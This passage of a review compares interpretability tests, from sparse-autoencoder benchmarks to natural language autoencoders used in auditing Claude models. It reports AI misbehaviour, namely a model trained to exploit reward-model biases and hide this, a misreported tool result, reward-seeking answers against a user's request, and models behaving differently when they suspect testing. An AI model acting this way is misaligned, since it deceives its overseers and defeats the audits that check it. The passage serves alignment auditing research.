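They call this a supervised feature dictionary. To change the answer from Bob to Carl, they add u(answer = Carl) − u(answer = Bob) to the activation. They then check whether the model predicts the same word as it does when they insert the activation from a sentence that contains Carl. The supervised dictionary did well on this and other tests, so an autoencoder's failure could not be explained by the task being impossible.

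In the main comparison, an autoencoder's edit could change two latents, typically removing one and adding another. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise have passed by overwriting the whole activation.

Standard autoencoders did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, were competitive with it, and TopK autoencoders especially so. Testing only the standard design would have suggested that autoencoders can't control the model on this task. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did much worse, so this test does separate learned dictionaries from random ones, unlike some of the tests that Korznikov and colleagues used.

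The successful autoencoders had been trained on sentences from the task. Standard autoencoders did even worse when trained on general web text, which researchers normally use for large models, than when trained on the task. The reference dictionary also depends on choosing the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from the published circuit for the task, and they acknowledge that this kind of work is laborious and has so far covered only sentences built from templates.

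An autoencoder's training data can change the result even when the model and the task stay the same. On Anthropic's model with a hidden objective, auditing agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including documents about the objective, but failed with one trained on a corpus without those documents. Failure on these tasks is therefore stronger evidence against a method when the method has failed under several designs, selection rules and training sets.

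### From a ranking on a test to a ranking on a large model

A ranking of methods carries over only if the test measures what the user cares about and the differences between methods are larger than those caused by changing the model or the training recipe. SAEBench tests both conditions on ordinary language models. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, each with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures.

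| Measure | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well from the reconstructed activations |
| Automated interpretability | A written description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | One latent, or a few, can classify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | General latents, such as "starts with S", fire wherever they should |
| RAVEL | An edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
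| Unlearning | Suppressing some latents removes knowledge of biology but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Switching off a few latents stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switching off the latents for one class harms only that class's probe |

Researchers know facts such as a person's profession or a word's first letter, but nobody has a list of the model's features, so they can check only a small part of each dictionary against known answers.

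Designers have usually tried to improve reconstruction at a given L0. Loss recovered expresses this in terms of the model's predictions:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with reconstructed activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 12.5, the score is a high 0.97, even though a rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.8 can undo a large part of a model's training.

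At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best on this measure and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs. But over the usual range of L0, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, RAVEL and removing spurious correlations. Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered for every design, but they made most designs other than Matryoshka worse at removing spurious correlations. Someone who chose an autoencoder by reconstruction would often have picked a poor one for these other purposes.

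Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual proxy measures do not reliably lead to practical gains. Their data support this, though several of SAEBench's eight measures are themselves proxies, including the diagnostic tests of sparse probing and absorption. Other methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks, so the autoencoder design that scores best on SAEBench may still be a worse choice than another method.

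There is some evidence that rankings of methods carry over. Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering features on SynthSAEBench and also did best on most of the measures for Gemma. DAS did better than SAE latents both on RAVEL with Llama2-7B and on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's task about continents with Gemma-2-2B. DAS may keep this lead because it trains on the kind of swap that the tests score.

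One SAEBench result did not carry over to its second model, Pythia-160M. The ranking by reconstruction was much the same as on Gemma, but Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to the small model's weaker representations, which is also how they explain its absorption results. If they are right, a smaller model is sometimes the harder case, and a method that fails on it could still work on a larger one.

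Both models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a similar comparison of designs on a frontier model. Huang and colleagues advise rebuilding RAVEL for each new model before choosing a method for it. This is sensible because RAVEL's facts, such as those about Paris, are the same for every model, and only the prompts that the new model answers correctly have to be selected again.

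### From an error rate on a test to an error rate elsewhere

A tool's error rate on test cases carries over to new cases only if the two are alike in everything that affects the tool. Small random differences in training don't seem to matter much. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their models that held false beliefs about cake baking, using the same data in a different order, and the detection scores barely changed.

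Changes in how a model learned its quirk mattered far more. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 28.9% of attempts on models that had imitated a teacher trained on example conversations, but in 5.6% when the teacher had learned from preference pairs. The researchers had tried to make the imitators show the quirk as often as their teachers did. Generating new training data for one of the quirks also made it harder to find, even though the models showed it equally often. An auditor of a frontier model doesn't know which of these cases, if any, resembles a goal that arose by accident.

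The strongest results in that study also required a copy of the model from before it learned the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to this copy. A detection rate measured with the copy can't be used to predict how well an audit would work without one.

False alarms are a separate problem, because every model in Pando and AuditBench has something planted in it. Suppose a tool flags 90% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of models without one. About 95% of its flags are correct if half of the models have a hidden goal, but only about 15% are correct if one model in 100 has one.

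Frontier models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but its misalignment rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated. Those tests measured the model's behaviour, not the accuracy of an interpretability method, but the same effect could distort any error rate that depends on the model acting naturally.

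This inference has the weakest support of the three. It is also the one people need most to certify a model as safe, because they have to know how often the tool misses something.

### Natural language autoencoders, from a planted goal to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has tested one method on a model with a known hidden goal and used it to audit a frontier model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in sentences instead of latents. Their autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. A verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. A reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

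loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Both copies first practise on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. Explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after this practice and reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

A good reconstruction shows that the description distinguishes this activation from others, but a false description can do that too. This is the main objection in Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method by Chalnev, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

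Anthropic's own results fit the objection. The verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims. A false detail can evidently help the reconstructor by indicating the right subject.

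Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code between the two copies.

#### The planted goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the test with a known answer on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had the hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

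Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show a quirk and found descriptions of its activations that contained phrases like "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents about the fictitious paper, searching worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing. It did raise the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. Those agents mostly looked at data from later stages rather than the pretraining data.

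The scoring may favour the new method a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old one undervalued such evidence. They calibrated the new rubric on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then froze it.

The verbalizer might have mentioned reward models without reading them from the activation, because it began as a copy of the misaligned model and so had its own knowledge of the fictitious paper. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because verbalizers trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, while the one that succeeded read a layer just before the middle.

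The same result limits what one can conclude about Claude Opus 4.6, because the autoencoder that the paper evaluates for that model reads a layer two thirds of the way through. The best layer may well differ between models, but the success on Haiku doesn't show that this autoencoder would have revealed a similar goal in Opus.

#### The audit

The test does support the narrower claim that descriptions of activations can give an auditor a correct lead on something nobody thought to ask about. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions as leads and looked for other evidence before accepting an explanation. The table includes two cases from the audit and two further studies of the same model.

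| What the descriptions suggested | Separate evidence |
|---|---|
| An early version replied in Russian to an English prompt because it took the user for a Russian speaker | The team found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in another language |
| The model reported 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 because it had already calculated 491 | Attribution graphs showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's |
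| The model gave even numbers, against the user's request, because it knew they earned a reward | Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference made odd answers more common |
| The model suspected a test without saying so | The measure moved as expected in three kinds of experiment |

The evidence about Russian is the most convincing, because the training examples exist independently of any interpretability method. The attribution graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but they can't confirm the references to deception that also appeared in the descriptions at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret those references as the model noticing a discrepancy, since they appeared only at the misreported answer. The experiment with even numbers used an artificial prompt, and the behaviour apparently could not be reproduced through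 the public interface.

The researchers could not directly check whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

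The measure rose when researchers steered the model towards awareness of evaluation and fell when they steered it away. It stayed the same or fell when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something related to the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but it doesn't mean the percentages can be read as probabilities, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less awareness than Claude openly expressed.

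The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, an ordinary response would have a 5% chance of being flagged if they sampled 50 tokens and a 39% chance if they sampled 500.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public summary of the research, goes further than this evidence when it presents the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Such wording is common in the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) estimates that 47 to 54% of the interpretability claims it examined use stronger language than their methods justify, although its classification of individual claims was only moderately consistent.

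#### Errors on other models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, worked with Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and had to change the training method to curb the growth of such claims. The two groups measured false claims differently, but the difference in their results is a good reason to measure the rate again for each model. These rates cover only claims that one can check against the text, and claims about what the model is thinking could be more or less accurate.

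*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests closer to what auditors do. In one, the autoencoder has to reveal something that Qwen3-8B picks up from a text but can't reliably state, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the text itself.

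We would learn little from running the same test on Claude Opus 4.8, which is much better at answering from the text alone and so leaves less hidden knowledge to reveal. The facts about the essays are still true, but they no longer test the method once the model is more capable. Bazzani and Mossing recommend finding new attributes that the larger model can't report.

Reconstruction was also an unreliable guide to usefulness. All scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the historical period of a text and the techniques behind answers to mathematics problems. SAEBench found the same mismatch for sparse autoencoders.

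### Proxy tasks or controlled benchmarks?

Researchers disagree about which kinds of tests are worth the effort. Štefánik and colleagues consider benchmarks such as RAVEL and InterpBench valuable for developing methods but too controlled to explain much about frontier models. Their alternative, the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, scores predictions about whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after the problem is changed. Half of its 180 problems were previously unpublished.

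The disadvantage is that good predictions don't require understanding the model, as the confidence-based classifier's early lead over the probe suggests. Activations may also add little to what can be learned from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing cite work in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour.

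A Google DeepMind team argues for proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models, chosen because success on them would be progress towards a real safety goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and says it learned little from improving their reconstruction and far more from trying to use them. It concluded that they are good for discovering unexpected things but not good enough to justify the field's investment. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and developing more complex ones only when these fail.

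The team also warns that people can optimise for a proxy task until their results no longer measure progress towards the goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable review, considers this the main risk of the approach.

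Other critics object to the priorities themselves. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pursuit of measurable results crowds out understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, where nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how theirs would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Examples from the history of science can't settle this, because they leave out the many curious people who found nothing.

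Controlled benchmarks are useful because they can show why a method fails. A proxy task might have shown that an autoencoder was bad at detecting first letters, but it took a toy example with four known features to show that absorption lowers the training loss, which then suggested what a better design would have to change. Controlled tests are also easy enough to repeat with different settings. Szablewski and colleagues recommend doing this for model organisms, using several training methods and several base models, and drawing no conclusions from a single organism.

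The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest, since Google DeepMind lists finding a planted goal as an example of a good proxy task. The test on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why such a task is useful alongside real audits. Researchers knew the model had a planted goal, so they could see that an autoencoder on the later layer had missed it. If the same thing happened in an audit of Opus, they would see only descriptions that didn't mention a goal, and couldn't tell from those that one had been missed.
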